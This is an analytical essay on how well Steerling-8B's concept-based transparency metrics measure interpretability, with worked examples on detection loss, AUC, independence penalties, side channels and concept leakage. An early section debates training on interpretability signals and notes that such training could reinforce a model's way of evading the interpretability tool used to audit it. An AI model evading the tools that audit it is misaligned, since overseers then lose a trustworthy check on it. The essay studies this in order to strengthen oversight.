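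The same objection came up in adebayoj's (2026) Hacker News thread, *Steerling-8B, a language model that can explain any token it generates*. One of the developers replied that the concept layer, unlike a sparse autoencoder, is trained with the rest of the model, and that the linear output layer by design makes the concepts causally affect the output. This doesn't answer the objection that the concept loss has lost value as evidence, because the effect of a badly named variable can also be calculated exactly.

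The wider debate is about whether developers should use interpretability signals (numbers computed from a model's internal states) in training. Nanda argues that all training optimizes some proxy for what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for internal states. He thinks the strongest worry is that developers will lose interpretability as a test set, a way to audit models that hasn't been used to train them. But he doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as one.

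*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems will probably look like "training on interp"* (2026) argues that the effect of optimizing a metric depends on how fast training improves the property being measured compared with how fast it degrades the measure. Suppose 99 percent of the variation in a measure's readings initially comes from the property and 1 percent from the measure's own errors. If developers use the readings only to decide which outputs to reward, and the property is about as easy to learn as exploiting the errors, training will mostly strengthen the property.

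A metric is more likely to lose its value as evidence when training can calculate how each activation affects it and adjust the activations directly, because a slight shift in them may change the metric and little else. Steerling-8B's concept loss works this way, but the model's concept variables also feed the output layer. A shift that changes a variable can therefore change the model's predictions too, and the language modelling loss discourages shifts that make those predictions worse.

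Byrnes thinks Mowshowitz's rule is right for language models, unless interpretability tools become far better than today's. He defends a possible exception based on the human brain, in which a reward depends on a reading of the system's beliefs but directly changes only its desires. Training then cannot directly distort the beliefs the tool reads, although Byrnes later added that it could still reinforce a way of evading the tool that arose by chance. Steerling-8B lacks this separation because the concept losses and the language modelling loss train one network together.

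Several other proposals would allow training on some signals if developers keep something else for testing. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), an essay from a company that wants to use interpretability to guide training, suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. The training tools would have to use little compute because they run constantly, while the tests could be slow and thorough. Goodfire concedes that the two sets will be less independent if their tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts.

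*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) likewise does not rule out training on any proxy in advance, provided that measures uncorrelated with it remain available. It notes that two measures can be correlated because they miss the same failures, or because training on one also degrades the other. Steerling-8B's metrics are vulnerable to the first problem because Mistral contributed to both the labels and the label agreement ratings.

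*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a stricter approach, in which developers evaluate a model's last version before training on interpretability signals and trust the new version no more than the old one. This would work for a developer who adds such signals late in training. But Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on its concept loss from the start, so there is no earlier version with working concept variables to test.

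### Why a bad score still counts

Training on a metric weakens good scores as evidence much more than bad ones. Suppose the metric tests a necessary condition, so that a legible model should almost never do badly on it. After training, 99 percent of legible models and 60 percent of illegible ones score high. If half of all models are legible, a model with a high score has about a 62 percent chance of being legible. A model with a low score has only about a 2 percent chance, because 40 percent of illegible models score low but only 1 percent of legible ones do. In the original example, before any training on the metric, that chance was 10 percent. A bad score can therefore become stronger evidence after training, because the model failed despite being trained to pass.

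This holds only if the condition is necessary and the test measures it properly. Separation may not be necessary, since variables for "dog" and "pet" can share a good deal of information without confusing anyone. A poor match to the labels can also be the fault of the labels. A model that correctly excluded construction cranes from "birds" would score lower against the careless annotator's labels.

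Concept contribution is a better candidate. If the residual supplied 80 percent of a model's predictions, concepts could not explain most of what the model does, however good its other scores were. Steerling-8B's score of 0.876 rules out that failure on average, but a model with the wrong names on half its concepts could get the same score.

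## Concept detection

Steerling-8B's score for concept detection is its concept loss on held-out text. The annotator labels whole chunks of text, while the model gives every concept an activation at every token. To compare the two, Guide Labs treats the activation $k_{c,t}$ as the probability that token $t$ expresses concept $c$. It then calculates the chance that the concept appears at least once in the chunk:

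$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t \in \text{chunk}} (1 - k_{c,t})$$

The product is the chance that no token expresses the concept, if the tokens are independent. The loss is the cross-entropy between the result and the annotator's label $y_c$, which is 1 if the chunk has the label and 0 if it doesn't:

$$L_{\text{concept}} = -\sum_c \left[\, y_c \ln k_c^{\text{chunk}} + (1-y_c)\ln\left(1-k_c^{\text{chunk}}\right) \right]$$

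Suppose a chunk has three tokens, "hot", "apple" and "pie", and their "dessert" activations are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The chance that none of them expresses dessert is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.072, so the model gives the chunk a 92.8 percent chance of containing the concept. If the annotator labelled the chunk "dessert", this concept adds −ln 0.928, or about 0.07, to the loss. If not, it adds −ln 0.072, or about 2.6.

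### One active token is enough

The loss would be the same if "hot" had an activation of 0.928 and the other two tokens had none. A low loss is therefore evidence that the model detects when a chunk is about dessert, but not that it identifies which words are about dessert.

When a concept is present, the concept loss does little to correct a misplaced activation, because a high activation at any one token is enough. If "hot" already has an activation of 0.99, raising "pie" from 0 to 0.9 lowers the loss by less than 0.01. When a concept is absent, every activation raises the loss, so training pushes the concept down at every token. In a chunk of 150 tokens, an activation of just 0.001 at each token adds up to a 14 percent chance that the concept is present.

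The language modelling loss may help concepts activate at the right tokens, since a concept affects the logits at the token where it is active. Location affects the explanations people see, because Steerling-8B explains a chunk by multiplying a concept's activation at each token by how strongly the concept promotes that token, then adding up the results. If "dessert" is active at "hot" and not at "pie", the explanation shows it contributing to the wrong word.

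To train the model to respond to steering, Guide Labs needed to know which tokens express a concept. That information was missing, so it used a separate dataset of about 400 million tokens with labels on individual tokens. None of its four transparency metrics uses those labels.

### What the labels contain

The annotator learned from chunks that Mistral had tagged. If one of a chunk's tags belonged to a concept, the chunk became a positive example of that concept. The labels are called positive-only because nobody asked Mistral which concepts a chunk lacked. A missing label could therefore mean either that the concept was absent or that Mistral had left it out.

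Guide Labs trained the annotator with a loss designed for positive-only labels. It chose not to judge the annotator by precision (the share of positive predictions that match the labels), because a correct prediction of an unlabelled concept would count as an error.

Steerling-8B uses a cruder concept loss, which sets $y_c$ to 0 for every concept the annotator left out. A model that correctly detects a dessert the annotator overlooked therefore gets a loss of 2.6 instead of 0.07. Ismail and colleagues described such concepts as "unknown" rather than negative, but their loss also compared the model's predictions with a yes-or-no label. The annotator can also assign only a limited number of concepts to each chunk, so a chunk that covers many topics may be missing some correct labels.

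The LLM judge gave the annotator's labels an average rating of 2.94 out of 5, which suggests that they are mediocre. Guide Labs deliberately set a permissive threshold for success of 2, a rating that means only a tangential connection or a surface-level mention. The average ratings for individual concepts centred near 3.3, higher than the average over all predictions, which suggests that the annotator is less accurate with the concepts it predicts most often. The judge rated only concepts that the annotator had predicted, so the ratings don't measure how many it missed.

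The same pipeline labels the held-out text for Steerling-8B's detection score, so the score can reward the model for copying the annotator's errors. The annotator is a fixed network that gives the same text the same labels every time, so its errors follow patterns in the text that a larger network can learn. If the errors were random instead, no model could predict them, and a model trained on billions of chunks might become more accurate than its labels.

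### What a model that ignored the text would score

Almost every concept is absent from almost every chunk, so a model can get a low concept loss by predicting that every concept is unlikely. Steerling-8B's loss of 0.002 is close to the perfect score of 0, but this does not by itself show that the model detects concepts well. The baseline below is a rough estimate based on figures in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Guide Labs has not published this number.

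In the test that the judge rated, the annotator made 4.93 million predictions for about 597,000 chunks, which is about 8.3 concepts per chunk. With 33,732 concepts in the vocabulary, the average concept appears in about one chunk in 4,100, a rate $p$ of about 0.000245. A predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept this probability would have an average loss per concept of

$$-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) \approx 0.0023$$

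The reported 0.002 is rounded, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.0015 to 0.0025, a range that includes the baseline. By comparison, the loss would be about 0.0003 for a detector that shortlisted about 16 concepts for each chunk, half of them correct, and gave each one a probability of 50 percent.

The estimate assumes the reported score is an average over concepts, although the formula sums over them. If the score were a sum, the model would have to give the typical correct label a probability above 99.9 percent, which isn't plausible with labels this rough.

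The estimate also assumes that the evaluation text has as many labels per chunk as the annotator's test set, and the baseline is very sensitive to this. With twice as many labels, the baseline would be about 0.0042, and Steerling-8B would do much better than a predictor that ignored the text. The concepts that Atlas derived directly from Mistral's tags were sparser, at about 4.2 per chunk. At that density, the baseline would be about 0.0012, and Steerling-8B would do worse than that predictor.

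Uneven concept frequencies would lower the baseline further. Suppose one concept appears in 19 percent of chunks and another in 1 percent. Without using the text, a predictor that assigns both a probability of 10 percent has an average loss of 0.33, while one that assigns each concept its own frequency has a loss of 0.27. Some of Atlas's concepts are far more common than others, so a predictor that used their frequencies would have a loss below 0.0023.

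However, the concept loss alone can't distinguish an excellent detector from a predictor that ignores the text, because both can have a loss near the baseline. Suppose a model gave every correct label a probability close to 100 percent, but also gave every absent concept a probability of 0.2 percent. Its average loss would also be about 0.002. An average activation of only about 0.000013 across a chunk of 150 tokens would produce that 0.2 percent.

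This also makes it harder to interpret the improvement with scale. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of model size and training data, and finds that concept detection depends more on size. Its fitted loss for a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens is 0.0023, about the same as the estimated baseline. Guide Labs suggests that size may matter more because a larger hidden state has more room to encode a large vocabulary of concepts. But the loss would also fall if larger models had lower background activations without being better at identifying which chunks contain a concept.

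That might explain why Ismail and colleagues found that detection stayed flat as models grew. They measured detection by AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks chunks, not on the probabilities it gives them.

### What AUC adds

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen chunk with a concept gets a higher score for it than a randomly chosen chunk without it. Suppose two chunks about dessert get scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and two other chunks get 0.4 and 0.1. The dessert chunk scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a dessert chunk and a non-dessert chunk, so the AUC is 75 percent. A predictor that ignores the text gets 50 percent, no matter how rare the concept is.

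In the February 2026 release announcement, Guide Labs reported an AUC of 96.2 percent for Steerling-8B's supervised concepts on held-out data. This is much better evidence of detection than the concept loss, because a model can't get that score just by learning how common each concept is, at least if the AUC was calculated separately for each concept.

Guide Labs doesn't specify in the announcement how it combined the results for different concepts. If it averaged the AUCs for each concept, the result barely reflects how well the model detects any small group of concepts. Eight of the annotator's 33,732 labels are relevant to alignment. If the model's detection of all eight fell from 96.2 percent to chance, the average would drop by about 0.01 percentage points.

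If it pooled all concept-chunk pairs instead, common concepts would count for more. A model could then raise its AUC by giving common concepts higher scores in every chunk, so part of the 96.2 percent might reflect how common each concept is.

### False alarms for rare concepts

Users of Steerling-8B's explanations would like to know how often a reported concept is really present. This is the detector's precision, which can be very low for rare concepts even when the AUC is high.

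Consider a detector that catches 80 percent of true cases and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the other chunks. If the scores of chunks with and without a concept follow two bell curves of equal width, such a detector has an AUC of about 96 percent, close to the reported figure. Its precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)}$$

With $p$ at 0.000245, about 0.4 percent of the concepts the detector flags would match the labels. Applied to all 33,732 concepts, the detector would flag about 1,700 in a typical chunk, of which between six and seven would match.

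Some of the apparent false alarms would be concepts the annotator missed, but this can't account for many of them. Even if the annotator missed as many concepts as it found, precision would be below 1 percent.

On the same bell curves, a stricter threshold with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent would raise precision to about 6 percent, but the detector would catch only about 28 percent of true cases. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and a model could do much better among its most confident predictions. The AUC doesn't show whether it does, because it averages over all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

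Steerling-8B keeps up to 32 supervised concepts at each token instead of using a fixed threshold, and explanations rank concepts by how much they contribute to the output. This avoids lists of 1,700 concepts. But if a chunk has about eight labels, even a perfect detector that filled all 32 places would include about 24 concepts that the annotator didn't assign. These would hardly affect the explanation if the model gave them activations close to zero. Neither the concept loss nor the AUC shows whether it does, because neither measures precision among the top-ranked concepts.

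### Noisy labels and changed data

Label errors put a limit on how well an accurate detector can score. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the positive labels are wrong, and the wrongly labelled chunks are otherwise like any other chunk without the concept. A detector that ranks every true case above every other chunk would win all of its comparisons for the correct labels but only half for the wrong ones, so its measured AUC would be

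$$(1-\alpha) \times 1 + \alpha \times 0.5 = 1 - \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

If 20 percent of the positive labels were wrong, a perfect detector would get 90 percent. For it to reach 96.2 percent, fewer than about 8 percent could be wrong. If the annotator's labels are worse than that, which seems possible given their average rating, part of Steerling-8B's score would have to come from learning the annotator's errors. The calculation is too strict in one respect, because labelling errors are often near misses. Even a good detector might give a fairly high "dessert" score to a chunk that mentions cake in passing.

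*Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier concept bottleneck models for text don't reliably detect their concepts, which makes their explanations unfaithful. Bhan, Choho and colleagues' method, CT-CBM, chooses concepts partly by how easy they are to detect. They report that it detects its concepts more accurately than competing methods. But they used a language model to label both the training and test texts, so their test also measures agreement with that model.

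Choosing detectable concepts is reasonable, because an explanation is of little use if the model can't recognize the concepts in it. But it makes detection scores harder to compare, since a method can score better by choosing easier concepts. To measure how detectable a concept is, CT-CBM predicts that it is present in the half of the texts with the highest scores for it. Bhan and colleagues grade these predictions by their F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found. If a concept appears in 2 percent of texts, at most 4 percent of the positive predictions can be correct, and the F1 score can't exceed about 0.08. A concept that appears in half of the texts can reach 1. The selection therefore favours common concepts, even if the model could detect rare ones well with a better threshold.

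A detector that agrees perfectly with good labels can also fail when the data changes. When Koh and colleagues changed the backgrounds in their bird images, their models made more than twice as many errors on the birds' attributes. Similarly, a text model might recognize "dessert" by the layout of recipe websites. It would do well on held-out pages from the same websites, which share that layout, but miss a dessert in a novel.

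Even if a detector works equally well on new text, its precision depends on how common the concept is there. The detector with a precision of 0.4 percent would reach 64 percent on hospital text where a medical concept appears in 10 percent of chunks, with the same model and AUC. If it were looking for a warning sign that appears in one chunk in a million, it would raise about 62,500 false alarms for every case it caught.

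## Separation and the share of a prediction that runs through concepts

A model could detect every concept correctly and still base its predictions on something else. Two of Guide Labs' metrics, concept contribution and the separation between supervised and discovered concepts, are relevant to this possibility.

Duplication makes explanations misleading. If a discovered concept repeats what "dessert" encodes, an explanation will split the contribution of that information between a named concept and an unnamed one. If someone switches "dessert" off, the duplicate will still influence the prediction.

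### The independence loss

Steerling-8B's separation score is its independence loss, calculated on held-out text. The loss penalizes covariance, which is positive when two numbers tend to rise together, negative when one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero when there is no such trend. For $B$ tokens and a hidden state with $d$ entries, the formula is

$$L_{\text{indep}} = \frac{1}{d^2(B-1)}\left\lVert \Psi^\top \Phi \right\rVert_F^2$$

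Φ is a table of the supervised parts of the hidden state, with one row per token and each column's average subtracted. Ψ is the same table for the discovered parts. Multiplying them pairs every entry of the supervised part with every entry of the discovered part, which makes about 16.8 million pairs in Steerling-8B. The double bars mean squaring each result and adding up the squares.

Suppose each part has only one entry, and the supervised part is 1, 2 and 3 at three tokens while the discovered part is 2, 4 and 6. Subtracting each part's average gives −1, 0, 1 and −2, 0, 2. The products of the paired values add up to 4, so the loss is 4²/2, or 8.

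The score has no natural unit. The formula squares a sum over tokens but divides by $B-1$ only once, so the score tends to grow with the amount of text. Counting the same three tokens twice would raise it from 8 to 12.8. Models can therefore be compared meaningfully only if their scores are measured on the same number of tokens.

### Lowering the loss without separating anything

Covariance detects only straight-line relationships. Suppose one entry of the supervised part, $x$, measures how positive a passage is, and follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). A discovered concept supplies $y = x^2 - 1$, which is high when the passage expresses strong feelings of either kind. Since $x$ averages zero, the covariance is

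$$E[x(x^2-1)] = E[x^3] - E[x] = 0$$

Positive and negative values of $x$ are equally likely, so their cubes cancel out. The loss therefore treats $x$ and $y$ as perfectly separate, although $x$ determines $y$ exactly.

The loss also depends on the size of the parts. If the discovered part in the three-token example shrinks from 2, 4 and 6 to 1, 2 and 3, the loss falls from 8 to 2, even though the two parts still rise in step. Halving one part always cuts the loss to a quarter.

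Other measures of separation, such as cosine similarity, depend on the angle between two vectors and not on their length. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, trained image classifiers with a penalty based on cosine similarity. Adding the penalty raised accuracy on bird species from 83.6 to 84.1 percent. This suggests that a model can be trained for separation without losing accuracy, but not that separation makes the model easier to understand.

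### Two replies

Guide Labs chose a linear measure because Steerling-8B's output layer is linear. The company argues in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that linear independence is therefore "the exact property concept attribution requires". If all the covariances are zero, the supervised and discovered contributions to any logit are uncorrelated across tokens. In the example above, a linear layer can't calculate $x^2$ from $x$, so $y$ gives it something it couldn't get from the supervised part.

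This is a good reason not to call $y$ redundant for the output layer, but it's less reassuring for a person reading the explanation. Suppose "medicine" and "law" each appear in half of all passages, independently of each other, and a discovered concept is active when exactly one of them is present. Its covariance with each is zero. If that combination determines the next word, the explanation will attribute the prediction to an unnamed concept, even though "medicine" and "law" fully determine that concept.

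A linear output layer can encourage a model to rely on a side channel, a route by which information other than the supervised concepts reaches the answer. In one experiment in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025), models had to add two handwritten digits, and the concepts were the digits themselves. These concepts were sufficient for the task, but models whose last step was no more flexible than a weighted sum couldn't combine them properly, so they were accurate only when they depended on the side channel.

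The reply about size is stronger. The reconstruction loss penalizes any gap between the discovered part and its target, the remainder of the hidden state, so shrinking the discovered part has a cost. Suppose a discovered part that matches its target perfectly has an independence loss of $I$, and the target's average squared length is $R$. Multiplying the discovered part by $s$ gives a combined loss of

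$$(1-s)^2R + s^2I$$

which is lowest at $s = R/(R+I)$. If $R$ is 9 and $I$ is 1, the best choice is to shrink the discovered part by 10 percent. $R$ adds up squares over all 4,096 entries, so it is probably much larger than Steerling-8B's independence scores of around 2, and training would then gain little by shrinking. The score can still change for other reasons that affect the size of either part.

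### A score that follows the training recipe

Steerling-8B's independence loss rose sharply late in pretraining. Guide Labs interprets the rise as the supervised and discovered concepts coming to encode overlapping information, but it may be partly due to the two concept parts growing in magnitude. Concept contribution climbed from 0.62 to 0.85 during the run, so both parts may have been growing. If each had grown by 20 percent, the independence loss would have doubled with no change in their overlap.

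Guide Labs then revised the loss for mid-training, because the original would no longer constrain the residual once the model relied entirely on its own concept predictions. The new loss has two terms, each at half weight. The first measures covariance between the supervised and discovered parts, and the second measures covariance between the supervised part and the residual. The published metric covers only the first, so a residual that copied the supervised concepts wouldn't affect it.

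The score fell by 19 percent in mid-training, as it would if one part became 10 percent smaller. But contribution rose slightly over the same period, from 0.851 to 0.876, so shrinkage is not the most likely explanation. A score corrected for size would show whether shrinkage caused the drop.

The small models in the scaling study changed much more. Before their final training phase, the diffusion models had independence losses of roughly 30 to 80. Afterwards the range was about 5 to 20, and individual models' losses had fallen by a factor of 3 to 10. The other three transparency metrics barely changed.

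Guide Labs concludes that the independence loss is much more sensitive than the others to the settings that phase changed. According to the company's fitted curve, cutting the score to a third through scale alone would take about 160 times as much compute. The later scores are the relevant ones because they describe the models as people would use them. But the recipe affects the score so much that a better score is weak evidence that a model has learned a cleaner division between concepts.

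### The representation penalized and the representation used

Researchers working on disentanglement, which means training a network to store each underlying factor in a separate variable, ran into a related problem years earlier. For pictures of simple shapes, the factors might be shape, size and position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets to compare methods that learn such factors without labels.

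The models were variational autoencoders. For each variable, such a model calculates an average and a spread from the picture, draws a random value from the resulting bell curve, and rebuilds the picture from these values. Several of the methods penalized dependence between the sampled values. But when researchers later used a model's representation, they took only the averages.

Locatello and colleagues measured total correlation, which is zero when variables are independent, for both the samples and the averages. As the penalty became stronger, total correlation generally fell for the samples but rose for the averages. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, a method that directly penalizes covariance between the averages.

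Noise can produce this difference. Suppose the averages of two variables have variances of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, and sampling adds independent noise with a variance of 0.9 to each. The samples then have a correlation of only 0.09. For normal distributions, this gives a total correlation of about 0.004 for the samples and 0.83 for the averages. The penalty is almost zero, but the averages, which people use as the representation, are still heavily entangled.

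*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) also found that the averages had a higher total correlation than the samples in many models, but the averages' total correlation did not always rise with the penalty. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains the gap mathematically by showing that, under mild assumptions, the samples' total correlation has a bound that holds however the averages are distributed.

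Steerling-8B's pretraining had a milder version of the same mismatch. The independence loss applied to whatever discovered part entered the output layer, which was sometimes the exact remainder of the hidden state rather than the model's prediction, while the finished model uses only predictions. The model's held-out score worsened as pretraining relied more on predictions, so in this case the metric revealed a problem that Guide Labs then tried to fix.

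Locatello and colleagues also proved that independence alone can't identify the right factors. If size and position are independent standard normal variables, then their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are also independent standard normal variables. The two pairs fit the data equally well, but each variable in the second pair mixes size with position. A method therefore needs some further assumption or label to recover the pair a person would choose.

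The independence loss has the same limitation. Rotating the discovered part mixes its entries without changing its length or the loss, so a good score is not evidence that any single discovered concept stands for one recognizable idea.

### Testing separation by swapping concepts

A more direct test is to give a model the wrong concepts and see whether its answers change. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, did this with image classifiers that had both supervised concepts and a residual. They replaced each image's concept values with those of another image and left the residual unchanged. If the model needs the concepts and the residual holds no copy of them, accuracy should fall sharply.

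One group of models identified bird species from their attributes, using the same photographs as Koh and colleagues. Another sorted pictures into 100 classes, using 20 broader classes as concepts. Some models had a penalty on covariance between concepts and residual, much like Steerling-8B's, and others had a penalty on mutual information. Mutual information is zero only if two variables are independent, so the second penalty also penalizes curved relationships like $x^2 - 1$.

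| Model | Birds, own concepts | Birds, swapped concepts | 100 classes, own concepts | 100 classes, swapped concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 75% | 2% | 11% | 1% |
| Residual, no penalty | 79% | 75% | 60% | 59% |
| Residual, covariance penalty | 79% | 61% | 60% | 59% |
| Residual, mutual information penalty | 76% | 19% | 60% | 8% |

With the covariance penalty, models still identified 61 percent of the birds when given another bird's attributes. On the 100 classes, the penalty made no difference. The mutual information penalty worked much better, but it lowered ordinary accuracy on birds by three percentage points.

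This casts some doubt on the argument that a linear output layer needs only linear independence, because the last part of these networks was also a single layer. However, the covariance penalty was weaker than Guide Labs'. As Zabounidis and colleagues write the formula, it leaves out the pairing of the first concept with the first residual entry, the second with the second, and so on. The residual could have copied concepts in those positions without penalty, so Steerling-8B might do better on such a test.

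Zabounidis and colleagues also checked whether either statistic predicted a model's accuracy after it received the correct concepts. On the 100 classes, covariance explained at most 19 percent of the variation in that accuracy, while mutual information explained 56 to 88 percent for all but the smallest residuals. On birds, though, covariance was the better predictor at five of the seven residual sizes. Neither statistic seems reliable enough to replace testing the model with the correct concepts.

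Another approach is to allow for overlap between the concepts and the residual. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna, 2026) trains a model to estimate the covariance between them. When someone corrects a concept, the model also adjusts the residual by the amount the covariance implies. If "has wings" and a residual entry have a correlation of 0.8, raising "has wings" by one standard deviation raises the expected value of that entry by 0.8 standard deviations.

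Marcou and colleagues report that their method predicts better than competing methods and that interventions remain effective. Their adjustment would not help with $x^2 - 1$, because the covariance there is zero. But it addresses a weakness of editing one part of a sum, as in Steerling-8B's output layer, which is that the other parts stay unchanged.

Even perfect separation would not show how much a model uses its concepts. Debot and Marra point out that a side channel can contain nothing about the concepts and still determine every answer. A side channel full of duplicated information does no harm if the model doesn't use it.

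### Concept contribution

Guide Labs measures use with concept contribution. For the logit of a token $y$, it compares the sizes of the supervised, discovered and residual terms:

$$\text{contribution} = \frac{|\ell_y^{\text{sup}}| + |\ell_y^{\text{disc}}|}{|\ell_y^{\text{sup}}| + |\ell_y^{\text{disc}}| + |\ell_y^{\text{res}}|}$$

The score is the average over predictions on held-out text. In the earlier example of the token "wing", the supervised concept "birds" contributed 4.8 to the logit, the discovered concepts −0.1 and the residual 0.3. Using absolute values, the concepts' contribution is 4.9/5.2, or about 0.94, which is a fair description of that prediction.

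The formula gives a much less sensible answer when terms cancel. If the supervised part contributes +5, the discovered part −5 and the residual +1, the score is 10/11, or 0.91. But the two concept parts cancel, so removing both would leave the logit unchanged at 1.

The reconstruction loss makes some cancellation plausible. If the hidden state gives a token a logit of 1 and the correctly labelled concepts contribute 6, the discovered part's training target contributes −5. A discovered part that reached this target would bring the score to a perfect 1.0, even though it mainly corrected the supervised concepts.

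The independence loss squares the covariance between the two parts, so it discourages cancellation that varies from token to token, which makes the covariance negative. It doesn't discourage a constant +5 from one part and −5 from the other, because the covariance formula subtracts each part's average first.

A high score can also come from contributions that don't affect the choice of token. Suppose the concepts add 10 to the logits of both "wing" and "stone", while the residual adds 1 to "wing" and subtracts 1 from "stone". The score is again 0.91 for both tokens. If these are the only options, "wing" has a probability of 88 percent with or without the concepts, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

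Even meaningless concept parts can score above zero because the residual makes up the difference, so zero is not a realistic baseline either. If the supervised and discovered terms were large, independent random numbers from the same bell curve, the residual would have to cancel them, and the formula would average about 0.61. Steerling-8B's 0.876 is well above this, but by less than a scale from 0 to 1 suggests.

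The most important limitation is that the score counts the unlabelled discovered concepts. A model with contributions of 0 from supervised concepts, 9 from discovered ones and 1 from the residual would score 0.9. Guide Labs' announcement that over 84 percent of token-level contribution came from the concept module therefore doesn't mean that named concepts explained 84 percent of the output. Reporting separate shares for the three parts would be more informative.

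One of Guide Labs' experiments shows how much the unlabelled part can affect the score. The company compared two ways of storing the discovered concepts' embeddings in a small model. A full table gave a contribution score of about 0.90, and a compressed version gave about 0.80. Performance on the capability tests and agreement between supervised concepts and their names were about the same for both. Guide Labs chose the compressed version despite its lower score because it was about 15 times smaller.

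### Removing the residual

A model trained without a residual automatically has a concept contribution of 1.0. Guide Labs compared models with and without a residual at small scale and described this perfect score as true "by construction", not as a sign of a better decomposition. Despite that score, the model without a residual had a worse loss on held-out text throughout training.

Removing the residual from a finished model is more informative, because it tests whether the model's behaviour depends on the residual. In Guide Labs' February 2026 test, removing it had only a small effect, which is hard to explain if the model's predictions depended mostly on the residual, as in the cancellation example. Training had prepared the model for the test by dropping the residual at random, but the model still had to perform well without it.

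But benchmark accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. If removing the residual makes 10 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, accuracy is still 70 percent, even though at least 20 answers have changed.

Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score avoids this problem by measuring how often a model gives the same answer with and without information from its side channel. In the example, it would be at most 80 percent. Debot and Marra turn the side channel off by replacing its value with one that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. This keeps a constant contribution and removes only what the side channel reveals about the particular input.

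They also draw the boundary differently from Guide Labs, counting concepts learned without labels as part of the side channel because nothing in training ties them to a meaning people recognize. Applying this standard to Steerling-8B would mean turning off the discovered concepts along with the residual. The result would probably be much worse than in the February test, since the discovered concepts were trained to supply whatever the supervised ones left out. The standard may be too strict if people can later work out what the discovered concepts mean, but it would show how far the supervised concepts suffice on their own.

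Debot and Marra also used the difference between the two sets of predictions as a training loss. Without this loss, many of the largest weights in a linear model that predicted whether a celebrity looked young belonged to unnamed side-channel variables. With it, concepts such as "Gray Hair" had large weights, and accuracy fell from 84.94 to 84.75 percent. In their comparison on another model, randomly dropping the side channel during training, as Guide Labs does with its residual, increased independence less than the loss did.

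This score is still meaningful after training on it, because a model that gives the same answers on held-out data without its side channel doesn't need the channel for those answers. But the information may have moved into the concept variables. Debot and Marra limited this risk by rounding every concept to yes or no before the final prediction, whereas Steerling-8B's activations can take any value between 0 and 1.

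## Accurate concepts that carry hidden information

A variable that can take any value between 0 and 1 can hold more than a yes or a no, so training can cause concept leakage, where the variable also encodes information that the concept's name doesn't mention. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs names this as a risk for its own design and gives the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. An explanation would still correctly report how much the variable raised or lowered a logit, but a reader would attribute the whole effect to sports.

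### How a concept leaks

Suppose a model gives "sports" an activation of 0.91 in passages about men's sport and 0.97 in passages about women's sport. Both values count as "present", so the model passes a test of whether it detects the concept. But anyone who knows the encoding can tell the gender from the exact value.

The code costs almost nothing in concept loss. If the two kinds of passage are equally common, the average loss is

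$$\frac{-\ln 0.91 - \ln 0.97}{2} \approx 0.0624$$

A model that gave every sports passage 0.94 would have a loss of 0.0619, so encoding gender costs about 0.0005.

The benefit can be much larger. Suppose the next word is "he" or "she", and the rest of the text gives no clue. A model that guesses has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on that word. Now suppose a "sports" activation of 1 shifts the prediction toward "she" by 100 logits, and the rest of the hidden state shifts it toward "he" by 94. An activation of 0.91 then puts "he" ahead by 3 logits, and 0.97 puts "she" ahead by 3. With the activation that matches the right pronoun, that pronoun has a probability of 95 percent, and the loss falls to about 0.05. Training that minimizes the sum of the two losses will produce the leak unless the concept loss has over 1,000 times the weight.

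Contributions of 100 logits are implausible, but a network with a more flexible last part could magnify the gap in other ways. Steerling-8B's concept loss also allows much bigger gaps. One active token per chunk is enough to satisfy it, so the "sports" activations on all the other words can vary almost freely. They could all be 0 in men's sport and 1 in women's, and "sports" would then need to favour "she" by only 6 logits to have the same effect.

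### The experiments of 2021 and 2022

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage by making the bottleneck as narrow as possible. They trained models on the arthritis x-rays that Koh and colleagues had used, with only one of the ten clinical concepts. One concept carries fairly little information about the grade, so these models should have done badly.

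They compared three ways of training. Joint training minimizes both losses at once. Sequential training fits the concept part first, then fits the answer part to the concept part's predictions. Independent training fits the answer part to the true concept values. For reference, they also predicted the grade from the true concept values alone. The table gives the typical error on the scale from 0 to 3, with the one-concept results averaged over the ten concepts.

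| What the grade is predicted from | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential model | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent model | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.69 | 0.16 |

With joint training, one concept did almost as well as ten, and much better than its true value would allow, so the variable must have carried other information about the knee. Margeloiu and colleagues didn't report how accurate these single concepts were, so the experiment can't show that a detection score would have missed the leak.

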